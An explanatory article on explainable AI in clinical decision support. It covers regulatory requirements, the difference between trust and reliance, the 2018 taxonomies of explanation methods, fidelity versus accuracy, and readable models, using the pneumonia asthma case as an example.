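# Explainable AI in clinical decision support: how explanation methods are classified, and whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

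## Why clinical AI tools are asked to explain their advice

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis, a risk score or a drug dose. Older systems match the patient's characteristics against a stored body of medical knowledge. Newer ones use a machine-learning model, which developers fit to the records of earlier patients instead of writing its rules by hand. Explainable AI is the set of methods meant to tell people why such a model gave a particular output. In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) defined explainability as a system characteristic that lets a person reconstruct why the system made its prediction. They added that the terminology is unsettled and that many writers use "interpretability" and "transparency" to mean the same thing.

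A hospital patient with acute respiratory failure may have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting obstruction of the airways), and the treatments differ. Clinicians working alone get the diagnosis right about 73% of the time, according to a 2023 JAMA study summarised in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The Michigan researchers gave clinicians an AI model's rating of whether the patient had each condition. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation in the form of a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the chest X-ray behind the rating. Colour over a cloudy patch of lung fits a rating of "pneumonia likely", while colour over the shoulder suggests that something has gone wrong.

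Without the heatmap, the clinician has only the rating. This kind of model is an artificial neural network, which takes in an X-ray as a grid of brightness values and combines them through many layers of arithmetic. The arithmetic uses weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, and a network may have millions of them. No single weight stands for "fluid in the left lung", and the effect of one pixel depends on the pixels around it. The model is called a black box because even someone with a complete list of the weights could not follow how it got from image to diagnosis. Even a short formula can be a black box to the hospital that bought it if the manufacturer keeps it secret. Some models are simple enough to read directly, but others need a separate procedure, such as the one that produces the heatmap, to explain their output afterwards.

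Amann and colleagues compared AI tools with laboratory tests, which doctors rely on every day without being able to explain them in full. Medicine understands the chemical reactions behind a blood test in general, but nobody can explain the result of an individual test. For an AI tool, developers can often supply both a ranking of the inputs that matter overall and an account of the inputs that mattered for one patient. Amann and colleagues thought the account of the single case was important for riskier uses, because a tool that has passed its validation studies will still make mistakes, and clinicians cannot tell from its error rate whether it is wrong about a particular patient. These mistakes occur because medical data contain noise and recording errors, and because the patients in the training data never perfectly represent the patients a hospital later treats.

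### The claims made for explanations

Advocates of explainable AI usually promise that it will increase trust, improve error detection and make accountability clearer. These are separate claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

The argument from trust is that clinicians will ignore even an accurate tool if they cannot make sense of its advice, and that explanations will make them more confident in the tool and lead them to use it more. A questionnaire can test whether explanations increase clinicians' confidence. However, a false explanation might reassure them as well as a true one if it is plausible.

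Explanations are also expected to help people catch errors, which is a more demanding goal. Amann and colleagues argued that people can check an individual prediction for patterns that suggest a mistake, such as patient data unlike anything in the training set. They also described a model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that separated high-risk from lower-risk patients very well on X-rays taken there but did badly elsewhere. The model had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that the hospital used for its intensive-care patients. The machine's trace in the images was a spurious feature, meaning an input that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. An explanation that showed this trace driving the output would have exposed the problem.

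But Amann and colleagues meant that check for developers, who have technical training and can look through many images before a tool reaches a ward. A clinician has one patient and perhaps a few minutes. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers on the University of Michigan experiment, said that explanations could reduce the harm from biased models if they could help clinicians spot a model's faulty reasoning. In the experiment, the heatmaps did not protect clinicians from being misled by deliberately biased models.

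Explanations can help doctors account for their decisions, often after the fact. A patient who consents to a procedure is entitled to some account of how the doctors reached their recommendation. If the patient comes to harm, a court may have to decide whether the doctor was right to follow or overrule the software. Amann and colleagues found in 2020 that US law had not settled to what extent doctors must disclose their use of AI. They also reported a legal argument that contract and tort law would probably come to require explainability. A stored record of the inputs behind each recommendation could support accountability even if no clinician read it at the bedside.

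So a hospital might get one of these benefits without the others. A record kept for the courts doesn't help clinicians catch errors during care. A warning that an X-ray is blurred may help a clinician reject bad advice, even though it doesn't explain anything about the model. The possibility that matters most for patients is that an explanation may increase trust while making wrong advice harder to reject.

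### What regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision support software as a medical device unless it meets four conditions, which Congress added to the law through the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The agency's current reading of them is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance of 29 January 2026 that does not itself bind anyone. To escape regulation as a device, software must

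- not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain kinds of signal, such as a heart tracing;
- display, analyse or print medical information;
- support or provide recommendations to a health care professional;
- enable that professional to "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

The chest X-ray reader fails the first condition, so it is a device no matter how well anyone explains its output. The condition on independent review matters instead for software that works from the patient's record, such as test results, diagnoses, or a radiologist's written report.

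The FDA recommends that developers of such software state the intended users and patients, identify the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm and on what data. The output should also give the clinician relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or corrupted values. The agency applies these recommendations however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary. Much of what it recommends is documentation, and developers could supply a good deal of it without explainable AI methods. One of the agency's examples comes closer to explainable AI. A program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the written report, fails the review condition partly because the clinician cannot see which key variables influenced the recommendation.

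The FDA does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet the review condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. Its reasoning draws on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. The agency distinguishes errors of commission, in which the clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. The law firm Covington noted in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the agency moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth in January 2026, but still did not specify when a decision counts as urgent.

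The European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, a class that includes AI in many medical devices. Article 13, on transparency, requires the provider to design the system so that the deployer, here the hospital, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14, on human oversight, is quoted here in its original wording, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. It requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, and stay aware of their own possible tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls "automation bias".

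Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives individuals a right to an explanation, though it will rarely help the patient with the X-ray. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person significantly affected by a decision may obtain from the deployer a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only the systems in Annex III of the Act, which lists stand-alone uses in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. The list includes emergency patient triage, but not diagnostic tools that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. The right also does not apply where other EU law already provides one, which AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, reads as referring mainly to the EU's data protection regulation.

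The high-risk duties do not yet bind makers of medical devices. Under the original Act, all the rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the amending law of July 2026, postponed some of them, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety legislation. The law firm CMS lists medical devices among those products. The duties may also be reduced before they apply, because the amending law envisages that the European Commission may limit particular requirements where product legislation already gives equivalent protection.

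Both sets of rules seem to assume that clinicians are better able to reject a bad recommendation if they can see its basis or know about automation bias. Whether this is true is an empirical question, which the FDA partly acknowledges by saying that some developers may need to run usability tests to find out whether their software meets the review condition.

### Trust, reliance and error detection

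Testing that expectation requires distinguishing trust from reliance. *Trust* is the confidence in the tool that a clinician reports, usually on a questionnaire. *Reliance* is whether the clinician accepts, changes or rejects the tool's advice. A doctor can report doubts about a tool and still follow its advice at the end of a long shift.

*Overreliance* is accepting wrong advice, and automation bias is the habit of doing this. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, so a clinician who distrusts everything the tool produces does not have it either. *Error detection* is the share of wrong advice that the clinician rejects.

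A calculation shows why these distinctions matter. Suppose a tool advises on 100 patients, each with one of two possible diagnoses, and is right about 80. A clinician accepts 70% of the tool's advice but cannot tell which advice is right. She accepts 56 of the 80 correct recommendations and rejects 6 of the 20 wrong ones. Since there are only two options, rejecting a wrong diagnosis means choosing the right one, so she gets 56 + 6 = 62 patients right.

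Now the manufacturer adds an explanation that makes the advice more persuasive but doesn't help her tell whether it is right, so she accepts 90% of all advice, right or wrong. She follows 72 correct recommendations and rejects 2 wrong ones, for a total of 74 correct decisions, and her accuracy rises by 12 points. But she now catches only 2 of the tool's 20 errors, down from 6, so she follows wrong advice for 18 patients instead of 14.

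She could also get 74 patients right with a different explanation, one that doesn't change how she handles correct advice but helps her reject 18 of the tool's 20 errors.

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct diagnoses (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| Explanation that makes all advice more persuasive | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Explanation that exposes wrong advice | 56 | 18 | 74 |

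The pattern does not depend on these numbers. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the tool is right, and let *a* and *b* be the shares of right and wrong advice that the clinician accepts. Her accuracy is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*). If she cannot tell good advice from bad, *a* and *b* are equal, and her accuracy is (1 − *p*) + *a*(2*p* − 1), which rises with *a* whenever the tool is right more than half the time. Anything that makes her agree with such a tool more often will therefore raise her average accuracy, whether it is an explanation, a confident tone or an instruction from management.

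Gains of this kind are limited, because a clinician who accepts every recommendation scores 80, the same as the tool alone. To beat the tool, she must reject more wrong recommendations than correct ones. Even with the helpful explanation in the table, she falls short, rejecting 24 correct recommendations and 18 wrong ones.

Real clinicians are more selective than this and bring their own reading of the X-ray. Many cases also have more than two possible diagnoses, and a missed pneumonia does a different amount of harm from an unnecessary course of antibiotics. These complications change the figures but do not make the average more informative. In their review of the field, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) warned that high accuracy on past cases does not establish that a model is useful for diagnosis, and called for evaluating clinicians and AI working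 together. If such an evaluation reports only the pair's overall accuracy, the two explanations in the table look identical. To distinguish them, a study has to include cases in which the tool is known to be wrong and report separately what clinicians did with right and wrong advice.

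## How two surveys of 2018 classify explanation methods

An explanation in a hospital might be a coloured X-ray, a list of the blood results that raised one patient's risk, a chart of how a model generally treats age, or a replacement model that staff can read in full. A study that finds one of these useless is weak evidence about the others, so it helps to have names for them before assessing the research.

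Two surveys from 2018 classified explanation methods in ways that researchers still use. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, sorted methods by the problem each one solves and defined those problems formally. Adadi and Berrada (2018), in *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, took a wider view that included the reasons for explanations and the people who receive them. They searched six literature databases and preprints for terms such as "interpretable" and "black box", then followed the references and citations of the results, which gave them 381 papers from 2004 to 2018.

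Expert systems, which reason from rules that people write by hand, could already list the rules behind a conclusion decades before the 2018 surveys. Interest in explanation faded while researchers concentrated on predictive power, and returned once the most accurate models had become very hard to understand.

### Reasons for explaining

Adadi and Berrada found at least four overlapping reasons for wanting an explanation. Explaining *to justify* means giving reasons for a particular result, especially an unexpected one, so that an organisation can defend it as fair or meet a legal duty. Explaining *to control* means understanding a system well enough to find and correct unknown flaws. Explaining *to improve* means helping developers make a system better by showing them why it produced an output. Explaining *to discover* means learning something new from the model. Their example is AlphaGo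 Zero, a program that plays Go far better than any human, so people might learn strategies from it.

A hospital could want all four from a model that predicts which patients will return within 30 days of discharge. Managers may have to justify giving a follow-up nurse to one patient and not another. Engineers want to find the model's faults and fix them, and a researcher may hope to discover a combination of drugs that tends to precede a return to hospital.

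None of these purposes quite matches what a doctor needs when deciding whether to reject the advice about one patient. Explaining to control is the closest, but Adadi and Berrada meant debugging by developers. Explaining to justify could even hinder the doctor, because a method that gives reasons for every output will also give reasons for the wrong ones.

Adadi and Berrada thought that only some systems need explaining, and that the need grows with the opacity of the algorithm and the seriousness of a mistake. A system that targets advertisements therefore needs much less explanation than one that diagnoses patients. They also reported an objection from Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, who said that humans are not very good at explaining their decisions either. He thought that people could judge a system's credibility by watching its outputs over time. A hospital could learn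 only the system's error rate this way, not whether the current recommendation is wrong.

### The main distinctions

Adadi and Berrada organised their review along four axes: how to classify methods, how to measure explanations, how people perceive explanations, and whether explaining conflicts with predicting. The familiar distinctions between types of explanation all belong to the first axis.

Adadi and Berrada classify explanation methods partly by the complexity of the model. A model has *intrinsic interpretability* if it is simple or structured enough for people to read directly, so that the model is its own explanation. Their examples include short lists of if-then rules and scoring systems that add up a few small whole numbers. If such a model is accurate enough for the task, it needs no separate explanation. A more complex model needs a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of its output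 that a separate procedure produces after training. Adadi and Berrada saw a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as the main obstacle to using readable models, though other researchers dispute that this trade-off exists.

The taxonomy also separates explanations by scope. A *global explanation* covers the whole model, and a *local explanation* covers one prediction. Global explanations suit decisions about populations, such as those based on trends in drug consumption, while a doctor discharging a patient needs a local one. A global explanation can also cover just one component of a model, and a local one can cover a group of predictions, such as those for all patients on dialysis. Adadi and Berrada thought full global interpretability was hard to achieve in practice for models with more than a few parameters.

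*Model-agnostic* methods work on any model because they use only its inputs and outputs. *Model-specific* methods work on one type of model, usually because they use its internal workings. An agnostic method lets a hospital replace its model and keep the same style of explanation, or compare two products on equal terms. According to Adadi and Berrada, agnostic methods have the disadvantage of relying on a *surrogate model*, a simple model fitted to imitate the original. They warned that no theory guarantees that the surrogate represents the original model. They expected model-specific methods to give more accurate explanations because those methods explain the model directly.

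Most of the papers they reviewed dealt with model-agnostic methods, which they grouped into four families:

- *Visualization* includes surrogate models and charts that plot the model's output against one input.
- *Knowledge extraction* turns what a network has learned into rules, or transfers it to a smaller model, which is known as distillation.
- *Influence methods* change an input or an internal component and record how much the output changes, or trace the output back to the inputs.
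- *Example-based explanation* uses cases, either typical ones from the data or a *counterfactual explanation*, which is a small change to the input that would have changed the output.

The grouping of methods as model-agnostic is rather loose. Adadi and Berrada listed layer-wise relevance propagation among the influence methods, but it passes a relevance score backwards through a neural network, layer by layer from the output. This requires access to the network's interior, so the method is hardly model-agnostic. Some of the rule-extraction methods also examine networks unit by unit. A method's family therefore doesn't determine whether it is model-agnostic, which depends on what the method needs access to.

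### Four problems in symbols

Guidotti and colleagues began with a predictor, a function *b*: 𝒳ᵐ → 𝒴 that takes a record and returns a label. 𝒳ᵐ is the set of possible records with *m* features, and 𝒴 is the set of labels. In the readmission model, the features might include age and the number of admissions in the past year, and the labels are "readmitted" and "not readmitted". The dataset *D* = {*X*, *Y*} holds the records *X* of *n* past patients and their actual outcomes *Y*.

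Let *b* be a random forest, a collection of several hundred decision trees that vote on the answer. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "more than two admissions last year?", that ends in a label. Anyone can follow one small tree, but nobody can follow several hundred at once. In slightly simplified notation, the four problems are:

- *model explanation*: find a function *f* such that *f*(*b*, *D*) = *g*, with ε(*g*) = *E*;
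- *outcome explanation*: find *f* such that *f*(*b*, *D*) = *h*, with ε(*b*, *h*, *x*) = *e* for a record *x*;
- *inspection*: find *f* such that *f*(*b*, *D*) = *v*;
- *transparent box design*: find a learning function *L* such that *L*(*D*) = *c*.

In model explanation, *f* takes the black box *b* and the data and returns a global surrogate *g*, a second predictor that people can understand and that mimics *b* across all records. The function ε, which Guidotti and colleagues call an explanator, turns *g* into a set of readable explanations *E*. If *f* fits one small tree to the forest's predictions, *g* is the tree as a working predictor and *E* is the same tree drawn on paper. In 1996, a program called Trepan did this for neural networks by querying the network with as many cases as necessary and building a tree from the outputs.

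Outcome explanation is less ambitious. The imitator *h* only has to account for the prediction for one patient, and the explanation *e* applies only to that patient. For example, *e* might be that the forest predicts that she will be readmitted because she has had three admissions this year and her kidney function is falling.

Inspection uses no imitator and instead represents the black box's behaviour directly in a picture or text, *v*, such as a curve of average predicted risk against age.

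In transparent box design, the hospital trains a readable predictor *c* directly on its records and uses it instead of the forest, so the formula no longer includes *b*. This corresponds to Adadi and Berrada's intrinsic interpretability.

Guidotti and colleagues set aside two questions because they found too little literature on them: whether the person explaining the model can query it freely or has only a fixed set of its past decisions, and whether that person knows all the features the model uses. They also noted that the original training data are generally unknown in practice, although most of the methods they reviewed used those data. These could be serious limitations for a hospital that has bought a proprietary model. The hospital may be unable to run thousands of invented patients through the software, and if the vendor does not disclose every input, the hospital's surrogate might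 attribute a prediction to the wrong inputs.

Guidotti and colleagues sorted methods by the problem they address, the type of explanator, the type of black box and the type of data. The explanators include decision trees, rules, lists of important features and "salient masks", which highlight parts of an image or text. The black boxes are neural networks, deep neural networks (those with many layers), tree ensembles such as random forests, and support vector machines, which separate two groups of cases with a boundary. Another label covers methods designed for any black box. The data are tables, images or text.

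Their summary table lists 54 methods. Of these, 22 address model explanation, 7 outcome explanation, 13 inspection and 12 transparent box design. Forty work only on tabular data. Five use salient masks, the type of explanation that includes heatmaps on chest X-rays. All five address outcome explanation for deep networks that process images or text.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Guidotti and colleagues judged a readable predictor by two scores. *Accuracy* is the share of cases in which its answer matches the actual outcome. *Fidelity* is the share in which its answer matches the black box's, whether or not the black box was right.

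Suppose the hospital tests its forest on 100 past patients, half of whom came back within 30 days, and the forest is right about only 60. The hospital then fits a small tree to the forest's predictions, and the two agree on 95 patients, so the tree's fidelity is 95%. Since there are only two labels, either the forest or the tree must be right in each of the 5 disagreements. If the forest is right in 3 of these and the tree in 2, the tree is right about 60 − 3 + 2 = 59 patients, so it predicts readmission about as poorly as the forest despite its high fidelity.

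A surrogate's accuracy can differ from the black box's by at most the rate at which the two disagree, so here it must be between 55% and 65%. A vendor's claim of 95% fidelity is therefore no evidence that either model is right about patients.

A faithful explanation of a poor model can still be useful. If the tree's first test is which ward typed the record, the hospital has found a spurious feature. An accurate tree that often disagrees with the forest is more misleading. It might be right about 80 of the 100 patients but agree with the forest on only 62. Its rules would look medically sensible, and a doctor who read them might think well of the forest, even though they don't describe what the forest does.

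A surrogate with high fidelity may also reach its answers differently from the model it imitates. If nearly every diabetic patient at the hospital takes metformin, a tree that tests for metformin can closely match the outputs of a forest that relies on the recorded diagnosis of diabetes. *Faithfulness* refers to whether an explanation correctly describes what drove the model's output, and agreement between outputs is not enough to establish it.

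Some explanations, such as charts, cannot have a fidelity score because they make no predictions to compare with the model's. Guidotti and colleagues classed heatmaps as outcome explanations, even though their definition of outcome explanation requires a local predictor that mimics the black box. A heatmap makes no diagnosis to compare with the network's, so researchers need other tests to find out whether the coloured regions mattered to the model.

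### One readmission model under both schemes

The table below applies both schemes to the readmission model. Except where noted, the model is the random forest using tabular records, which Guidotti and colleagues would label a tree ensemble with tabular data. The labels and the choice of methods would change if the hospital rebuilt the model as a support vector machine or as a deep network that reads X-rays.

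| What the hospital gets | Guidotti and colleagues | Adadi and Berrada |
|---|---|---|
| A short list of if-then rules, learned from the records and used instead of the forest | Transparent box design; decision rules | Intrinsic, global, model-specific |
| One small tree that imitates the forest for all patients | Model explanation; decision tree | Post-hoc, global, model-agnostic; visualization (surrogate) |
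| A set of rules extracted from a neural-network version of the model | Model explanation; decision rules | Post-hoc, global; knowledge extraction |
| A list of how much each input raised or lowered one patient's risk, taken from a simple model fitted around her case | Outcome explanation; feature importance | Post-hoc, local, model-agnostic; visualization (surrogate) |
| Highlighted phrases in her discharge letter, from a deep network that reads text | Outcome explanation; salient mask | Post-hoc, local, model-specific; closest to influence methods |
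| A curve of average predicted risk against number of past admissions | Inspection; partial dependence plot | Post-hoc, global, model-agnostic; visualization |
| A measure of how far predictions move when a blood result changes | Inspection; sensitivity analysis | Post-hoc, global or local, model-agnostic; influence methods |
| A display of which units in a neural-network version respond to which patients | Inspection; neuron activation | Post-hoc, model-specific; no family of its own |
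| Past patients who are typical of those who came back | Transparent box design; prototype selection | Post-hoc, model-agnostic; example-based |
| A statement that one fewer emergency visit would have changed her prediction | Closest to outcome explanation; no explanator of its own | Post-hoc, local, model-agnostic; example-based (counterfactual) |

The two schemes are most alike in their basic divisions. Both separate models that people can read from explanations added later, and explanations of the whole model from explanations of one case. Both class Bayesian Rule Lists, a method that learns a short series of if-then rules, as a readable model. Both class LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case, as a local method that works on any black box. LIME produces a *feature attribution*, an explanation that scores each input's contribution to the output.

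The two surveys disagree about whether surrogate models and charts belong together. Adadi and Berrada group them under visualization, perhaps because people look at both. Guidotti and colleagues separate them, which is more useful to anyone checking a product because, of the two, only a surrogate can have a fidelity score. However, their inspection class mixes methods of different scope. It includes curves drawn for individual patients and integrated gradients, which researchers commonly use to attribute a single prediction to its inputs. A reader looking only under outcome explanation would miss both.

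The two surveys also classify typical cases differently. Guidotti and colleagues put all three prototype methods in their table under transparent box design, because the examples are part of how the model classifies. Adadi and Berrada regarded examples as something people can select afterwards to explain any model. A doctor who sees a list of past patients on the screen therefore could not tell whether it shows the model's real reasoning or is an illustration added later.

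Guidotti and colleagues had no category for counterfactuals. They noted that cases that fall just outside an explanation can be more informative than the explanation itself, though researchers rarely examined them.

### Whether a user decides better

Neither classification sorts methods by how their explanations affect decisions, so a heatmap that alerts a doctor to a mistake gets the same labels as one that leads her to make one.

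Guidotti and colleagues defined an explanation as an "interface" between people and a decision maker that is both an accurate proxy for the decision maker and comprehensible to people. Fidelity measures the proxy's accuracy. The researchers they reviewed mostly measured comprehensibility by the depth of a tree, the number of rules, or the number of inputs with a non-zero weight, which Guidotti and colleagues called a rough approximation. They also noted that interpretability depends on the user's expertise and available time, and that somebody facing an imminent disaster needs a simpler explanation than somebody processing a loan. Yet only a few of the methods they reviewed took expertise into account, and none was tested in a real experiment on how long people need to understand an explanation. This gap is significant for hospitals because the FDA doubts whether clinicians have time to review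 the basis of urgent advice.

Adadi and Berrada criticised Guidotti and colleagues for concentrating on mechanisms and ignoring evaluation. Their own review discussed three ways to evaluate an explanation, drawn from earlier work. An application-grounded test has the intended users, usually experts, use the explanation in their real task. A human-grounded test uses lay people and a simplified task. A functionally grounded test uses a calculation, such as a fidelity score, instead of people. Only the application-grounded test comes close to measuring whether a clinician catches a model's errors.

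They also described an experiment that shows why the other two cannot replace it. The experiment varied how many inputs a model used and whether participants could see its workings. People who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict, but the experimenters found no significant difference in how much people trusted the model or in how accurate their own predictions were.

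Adadi and Berrada found little work on evaluating explanations. About 5% of the papers they surveyed dealt with it, according to *Machine Learning Interpretability* (Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso, 2019), though this figure is second-hand and best treated as approximate. Carvalho and colleagues concluded that there was no consensus on how to assess the quality of an explanation.

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports a stricter count, based on a search of 18,254 papers. Of these, 253 explicitly mentioned human studies, user experiments or similar terms, and only 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, included an evaluation with people. The search could have missed evaluations described in other words, and the total includes many papers that did not propose a method. Among papers that introduce a new method at the major AI conferences, around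 one in five include an evaluation with users.

Medical imaging studies that involve clinicians cover only a small part of the classification. Of the 51 such studies counted in a 2026 review, 37 used feature attributions and 4 used intrinsically interpretable models. Poor results from these studies therefore mainly concern attributions, and the studies leave the value of intrinsically interpretable models largely untested.

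### Later revisions

Later classifications also sorted explanations by format, so a number, a rule, a sentence and a picture belong to different categories even when the same procedure produced them. Format matters for experiments because clinicians respond to what they see on the screen. Some researchers also made the assessment of explanations a separate branch of the taxonomy, alongside methods for explaining the data and the model.

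In *Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) argued that incompatible goals were slowing the field down and proposed splitting it by purpose into two cultures. "BLUE" explanations serve people and their values, while "RED" explanations serve to examine and validate the model. The split resembles Adadi and Berrada's distinction between justifying and controlling, but Biecek and Samek gave it much more weight. A heatmap that shows a developer a scanner's trace would be a RED explanation. A clinician deciding whether to reject a recommendation does not fit neatly into either culture, since she uses the system but also needs to question it.

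Language models have widened the field again. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), for example, covers methods ranging from readable models to large language models. A language model's written reasons for its own diagnosis are difficult to place in the 2018 schemes. In Guidotti and colleagues' notation, they look like an *e* (an explanation for this patient) without an *h* (an imitator whose agreement with the model researchers could measure).

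Concept-based methods, another addition, explain an output through ideas people already have names for, instead of through pixels or single measurements. A heatmap can show that a network responded to the middle of the chest, but the doctor still has to guess what it responded to there. A concept-based explanation would name the feature, such as an enlarged heart. Neither 2018 scheme had a class for such methods, although Adadi and Berrada cited Network Dissection, a framework that uses human-interpretable concepts to measure a neural network's interpretability.

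Some concept-based methods are post-hoc. For example, researchers can collect images with and without an enlarged heart, find how the trained network represents the difference, and measure how strongly that difference affects its diagnosis. Others build the concepts into the model. A *concept bottleneck model* first estimates each finding on a fixed list from the image, then makes the diagnosis from those findings alone.

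This design doesn't fit fully into either category, readable models or post-hoc explanations, because people can read the step from findings to diagnosis, but the step from image to findings is still a black box. One practical advantage is that a clinician can look at the X-ray and check whether the heart is enlarged.

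## Models that can be read directly and explanations added afterwards

The distinction between readable models and post-hoc explanations depends on both whether the explanation is the calculation that produced the output and whether the people who need the explanation can follow it. Concept bottleneck models are awkward to classify because there are two criteria.

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) focuses on whether people can read the function that makes the prediction. In an interpretable model they can, and the function is the same for every patient. With a post-hoc explanation, people usually read a surrogate, a second model that approximates the black box, while the black box still makes the prediction.

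Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, described an interpretable model as one whose designers have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or consistent with what experts know about the field. For example, they might require that predicted risk never falls as a certain measurement rises. She doubted that one definition could suit every field, and she saw a spectrum between fully transparent models and lightly constrained ones. For tabular data, she often used brevity as a measure of interpretability, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

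For a particular reader, then, a model has intrinsic interpretability if the answer to both questions is yes.

### Hard cases

A decision tree with thousands of leaves, or end points, shows its actual calculation, but it is unreadable as a global explanation because nobody can take in the whole tree. It may still be readable as a local explanation, because one patient's route through it can be short. If all routes are equally long in a tree with 4,096 leaves, each patient's route has only 12 yes-or-no questions, because 2¹² = 4,096.

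Rudin described a similar model made of hundreds of rules, any one of which is enough for a positive answer. If a bank uses such a model to refuse a loan, it can show the applicant the single rule that applied to her. Negative answers are harder to explain. If the model does not flag a hospital patient as high-risk, the full reason is that none of the hundreds of rules applied, and no clinician will check them all.

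A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so a short one is easy to follow. However, the weights are easy to misread when inputs are correlated. Suppose two blood tests, A and B, give nearly the same value in every patient. The risk formulas 2A, A + B and 5A − 3B then make nearly the same predictions, but the last one seems to show that a high B is protective. Each formula correctly describes its own calculation, but none is good evidence about what test B means medically. Rudin saw an advantage in having several equally accurate models, since experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them. But if experts choose a model because it seems plausible, its wrong predictions will also look plausible to them.

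Many neural networks calculate *attention weights*, which set how much of each part of the input goes into the next step. These weights are only part of the network's calculation. Suppose a network reading a patient's notes gives "cough" a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, and "anticoagulant" a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5. The network multiplies each weight by its value, so "cough" contributes 0.09 and "anticoagulant" contributes 0.5, despite its smaller weight. In a network with many layers, the value attached to one word also contains information from other words. A display of attention weights is therefore closer to a heatmap than to a readable model, even though no separate procedure produced it.

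Prototype networks can more fairly be called readable. Rudin described one by Chen, Li and colleagues, who added a layer to an image network to store typical parts of training images. To classify a photograph of a bird, the network might compare its head, throat and feathers with stored parts of a clay-colored sparrow. It scores each similarity and bases its answer on a weighted sum of the scores. The comparisons on the screen are the ones the network used, unlike past cases that a program looks up afterwards. But earlier layers, which people cannot read, calculate the similarity. If the network matches a patch of lung to a stored example of pneumonia, a doctor cannot tell whether it responded to the cloudiness of the lung or to the exposure of the X-ray.

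A concept bottleneck model has the same unreadable first stage, but that stage passes on named medical findings. A clinician who sees that the model has wrongly reported an enlarged heart can correct the finding and let the model recalculate the diagnosis. The names may still mislead if the model passes on probabilities instead of yes-or-no findings. During training, the first stage could learn to report "enlarged heart" as 0.62 for images from one scanner and 0.58 for images from another, and the second stage could learn to use the difference. A doctor would see two ordinary estimates of whether the heart is enlarged. Restricting the findings to yes or no leaves much less room for hidden information, but the diagnosis will suffer if the list of findings omits something important.

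### The asthma rule

One of the main arguments for readable models in medicine comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues described what happened in the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) and reanalyzed the data using a newer kind of model.

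The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model for predicting probabilities. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

The researchers also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. A conference abstract, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recounts that they asked the project's doctors about this rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment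 worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The data recorded outcomes after treatment, but the hospital needed to know how patients would fare if it sent them home.

The researchers were sure that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and they could have removed it, for example by retraining the network without the asthmatic patients. They still rejected the network because they could not tell what else in it needed fixing. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received especially intensive care, the network might have recommended against admitting them. The researchers went ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

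The newer model that Caruana and colleagues used is called a GA2M. It adds up separate contributions from single inputs and from pairs of inputs:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the probability of death and β₀ is a starting value. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve that people can inspect, such as risk against age, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a coloured grid for a pair of inputs. A contribution of one point raises a 10% risk to about 23%.

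Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352 others. It had one term for each of 46 inputs and 10 more for pairs of inputs. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, perhaps because those patients also received earlier or more intensive care. The 1990s project had not recognised these last two problems, although it also had readable models. The heart rate curve revealed a fault in the records, which had no values between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had treated them all as normal and entered zero.

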